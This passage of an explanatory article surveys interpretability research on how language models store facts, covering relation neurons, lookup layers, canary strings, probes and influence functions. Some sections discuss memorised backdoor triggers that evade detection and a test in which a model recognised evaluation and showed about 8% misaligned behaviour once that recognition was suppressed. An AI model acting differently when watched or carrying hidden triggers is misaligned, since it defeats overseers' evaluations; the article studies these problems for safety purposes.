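Facts fall between memorised passages and general skills on average, but they vary widely. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78%, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities barely changed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that common facts are more robust, although their ranking of the types of fact came from an earlier model and only roughly reflects how often each type appears.

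The result was cleaner in an image model trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. The edit cut the share of those labels it reproduced from about 82% to 3.5%, and raised the share of those pictures it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. The model had kept the general rule while memorising the exceptions, like the addition model that Du and colleagues studied.

For language models, the separation is less clean. The edit impaired arithmetic more than factual recall, so the flat directions do not hold only facts. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The edited layers come late in the model, so some of the lost facts may still have been present in earlier layers but harder to retrieve. The method can remove a large amount of memorised material at once, but it does not identify which direction holds which fact.

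### Relations are easier to read than subjects

Many facts share the same relation, such as a company's chief executive, so the argument from pure memorisation gives no reason to expect the relation in a question to be unreadable. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons tied to 12 relations, including this one, in two Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each relation, it picked the 3,000 neurons whose activations best distinguished prompts about that relation from other prompts.

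Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy for most relations, even on facts about people and companies that weren't used to choose the neurons. Setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference. The effect must therefore come from something the facts share. That could partly be wording, since prompts about the same relation use similar words, but some of the neurons also worked across languages.

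Even these groups do not match relations neatly. Liu and colleagues count every output of a layer's three weight matrices as a neuron, which gives 835,584 in the smaller model, so two random groups of 3,000 would share about 11. The groups for a person's mother and father shared 2,053, as might be expected of similar relations tested on many of the same people. But the groups for occupation and sporting position shared 297, and switching off the neurons for a star's constellation also worsened answers about which continent a landmark is on. Sometimes switching off one relation's neurons improved answers for another. For every relation except one in the larger model, the model still recalled some facts without the group, so the group was not essential to every fact of its kind.

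Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a similar division between subject and relation at the stage where the model extracts the answer. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads promote things associated with the Colosseum regardless of the relation, and others promote names of countries regardless of the subject. Neither group is reliable by itself, but "Italy" gets support from both, so it scores highest when the model adds their outputs. We can follow this addition step by step, but it starts from a vector for the Colosseum in which earlier layers have already stored the connection to Italy.

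## If lookups stay unreadable, what can still be checked?

Nanda and colleagues essentially gave up on explaining the neurons after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person. They recommend instead treating the early feed-forward layers as a closed component that turns a name into a multi-token embedding. Researchers would then study which attributes the embedding contains and how later layers use them, without asking how the early layers produced it.

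### Treating the lookup as a closed component

Researchers already treat a model's token embeddings this way. They look for meaningful directions in the vector for "Jordan", but they don't expect an algorithm behind its numbers. Nanda and colleagues think it is acceptable to describe fact lookup as a lookup table because the inputs are only the names of known entities. The same description would be useless for a whole language model, because there are far too many possible texts to list. Nanda and colleagues also expect most of the computation worth understanding to happen in the middle and late layers.

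The proposal works only if the early layers do little with a name besides looking it up. If they also combined the name with distant parts of the text, a table of names would miss some of what they do. In the fifth *Fact Finding* post, Google DeepMind cut passages down to their last few tokens and found that the early layers' vectors changed little. That could happen because the token itself dominates the vector in early layers, so the team also gave the model the token alone. Even after the first layer, five tokens gave a much closer match to the full-passage vectors than one. So the early layers use nearby tokens and depend less on distant ones.

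Because the match was imperfect, Google DeepMind calls the result a "soft specialisation". The team squares the cosine similarity to estimate roughly how much information two vectors share, so a similarity of 0.95 leaves about 10% unexplained. The team guesses that punctuation matched worse than word fragments because a model has to join fragments together before it can do much else with them, whereas a comma has a clear meaning at once and may already summarise the clause before it. Adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" also made little difference to the vector. These results are reasonable evidence that the lookup of names can be treated as self-contained, but not that everything the early layers do can be.

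### Facts nobody thinks to look for

If we can't read a lookup, we can't list its contents and can only test it with names we already have. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that we have found all the facts the layers add.

Lawrence Chan's example of this problem is the canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the creators of a test include in their files. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests for language models, used one so that developers could filter the tests out of their training data. Chan says models can often recite some of these strings anyway. A wide enough sparse autoencoder might find a feature for Michael Jordan, but Chan is unsure how the method would work for a one-off string with no internal structure.

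A canary string is harmless, but a model could also memorise a rare trigger, a string that makes it do something it otherwise never does. Such a trigger would be very hard to find. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits contains 128 bits, which at 2 bits per parameter would fill the capacity of 64 parameters. Guessing the string is hopeless, since even the first eight digits have about 4.3 billion combinations. We also can't work it out from other facts, because it is unrelated to them.

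As a partial reply, Nanda and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's performance the known facts account for. Suppose that removing the early layers raises the average loss on ordinary text from 2 to 4, and that replacing them with a table of known names and attributes brings it down to 2.1. The table then accounts for 95% of the layers' effect, which would be good evidence that it covers the common facts.

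It would provide almost no evidence about a rare trigger. If the trigger appears once in a billion tokens, a test on ten million tokens has only about a 1% chance of including it. Even if it appeared, and the table increased the loss on one token by 10, the average loss would rise by only a millionth. The missing 5% is also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the same difficulty with sparse autoencoders. The team had improved this kind of score without knowing how small the remaining error needed to be, or what a given error implied about what the autoencoders could do.

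Chan hopes that no "interesting" behaviour depends mainly on unreadable memorisation. If that is right, we might recognise the circuits that use stored facts even if we can't list them all. A memorised trigger matters only if later layers connect it to some behaviour, and that connection may be easier to read than the lookup. But a circuit that stays inactive until the trigger appears would also be hard to notice when the model is processing ordinary text.

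### Is full reverse-engineering still worth pursuing?

About a year after the study, Nanda called its results "fairly negative". He thought it had taught researchers a useful lesson, that they should try other approaches, such as transcoders. He noted that few others had built on the work. In September 2025, the interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

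Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its reasons include superposition that extends across layers, persistent approximation errors in sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when an experimenter removes one. The team now prefers practical tasks on which it can measure success.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal vectors, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts and understood very little else about what was happening inside the model. But they knew which behaviour to look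 for, and they would not know this if the model had an unknown trigger.

Google DeepMind calls fully reverse-engineering networks one bet among several. It does not claim that others should stop trying, but it wants researchers to judge this work by its results on practical tasks.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that understanding the mechanism can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, much as a debugger finds errors that a programmer would miss by printing a few values. Gao also argues that it helps predict whether a safety method will still work on future models. As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for simple behaviours of similar complexity. The older one, from 2022, uses more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The newer one uses about half a dozen channels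 and neurons.

However, the newer circuit comes from a model trained from scratch to have sparse circuits. Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in such models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests. A model whose weights are mostly zero also has less room for facts than a dense model of the same size, so we may not learn much from its circuits about how dense models look up facts.

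One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable, because answering a question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. A memorised trigger is one such structure. The commenter still supported most of the research Gao described, and objected mainly to setting a goal that is probably impossible.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue for studying weights directly. A transcoder computes its output differently from the layer it imitates, so it is a poor guide to how the layer will behave on unfamiliar text or how to edit its weights precisely. As a proof of concept, they used their decomposition to rewrite the part of a small model that predicts emoticons. They consider the method more or less ready for larger models, although so far they have decomposed only 28 million parameters.

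Apollo Research suggests that the weights a network uses to look up "The sky is blue" could form a single component. If this worked for a whole layer, the list of components would be an inventory of the layer's facts, including those nobody had thought to ask about. An earlier version of the method largely separated the computations in toy networks that had more computations than neurons, but Apollo Research reports that it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some of them together. These results are still far from an inventory of a language model's facts.

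### Asking the model

The simplest check is to question the model directly, but a fixed list of questions covers only what its creator thought of. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes a program that avoids this limit by asking for everything the model can output about one subject, then repeating the question for every new name in the answers. Starting from San Francisco, it might go to the Golden Gate Bridge, then Alcatraz, then Al Capone.

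Their largest run, on Germany, finished by itself after 6.3 days with 223,237 facts about 29,423 entities. It ended because the questions had stopped producing new names, so the model may still have held more facts. The same model listed about 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish but only 51,200 in English, so at least one of those lists was probably incomplete. Giordano and colleagues describe such a list as a lower bound on what a model holds. These lists also include errors. GPT-6-Luna, for example, placed the wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base instead of its top.

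Outside sources can be used to check only some of a model's claims. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three model families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects the models brought up. Even on subjects it covered, 30.5% of gpt-5-mini's claims could be neither confirmed nor refuted. Such a claim might be an obscure fact the model had memorised or something it had made up, so we can't tell from the articles alone how many facts the model stores.

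### Reading answers the model doesn't give

A model may also hold facts that it doesn't reveal when asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models on about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as who someone married or who wrote a book. Each model produced 1,000 answers per question. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on other questions to judge from the model's internal vectors whether an answer was right.

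Knowledge here means the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher. On average, the classifier found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

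Failing to get a fact out of a model is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. But Gekhman and colleagues could find these hidden facts only because they already knew the right answers and could add them to the list. We can use a probe to test for a fact we suspect the model has memorised, but not to find a string that nobody has thought of. Ranking an answer first is also easier than recalling it, because the answer only has to score higher than the wrong answers the model happened to produce.

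### Tracing facts to the training text

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer, which offers another way to investigate a fact without reading neurons. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well these functions work by training two GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia. They trained the first on all the text. Before training the second, they took each supported fact the first model had learned and removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the answer, along with many that mentioned only one.

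Of the 3,221 facts that the text supported well, the first model got about 660 right. The second model got 261 of these wrong and about 400 right. It may have learned some of those 400 from related text or from sentences that the filter missed. It also got about 160 facts right that the first model had got wrong, partly because removing names such as "Warsaw" eliminated plausible wrong answers.

Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at facts that the second model had lost, since those depended on the removed text. Of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest for each fact, at most 26% on average mentioned both the subject and the answer. Many of the others mentioned only one, such as Paris but not France. Influence functions can therefore find relevant text, but they don't reliably identify the sentences that state a fact. The models were small and the researchers trained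 each only once, so the results may differ for larger models.

Reciting a passage doesn't prove that the model was trained on that exact passage either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained on*, Liu et al. (2025) removed the training samples that a model had completed word for word, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete many of them, in some cases because near-duplicates or short overlapping passages remained in the data. This explanation is much less plausible for a long random string such as a canary, so a model that recites one has almost certainly trained on a copy of it.

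Anyone with the full training text can also look for memorised strings without guessing them, by giving the model the beginning of each passage and checking whether it continues it word for word. This could find a canary string that no list of questions would include. But it would take an enormous amount of computation for a large model, and it would miss a trigger that someone added by editing the weights directly.
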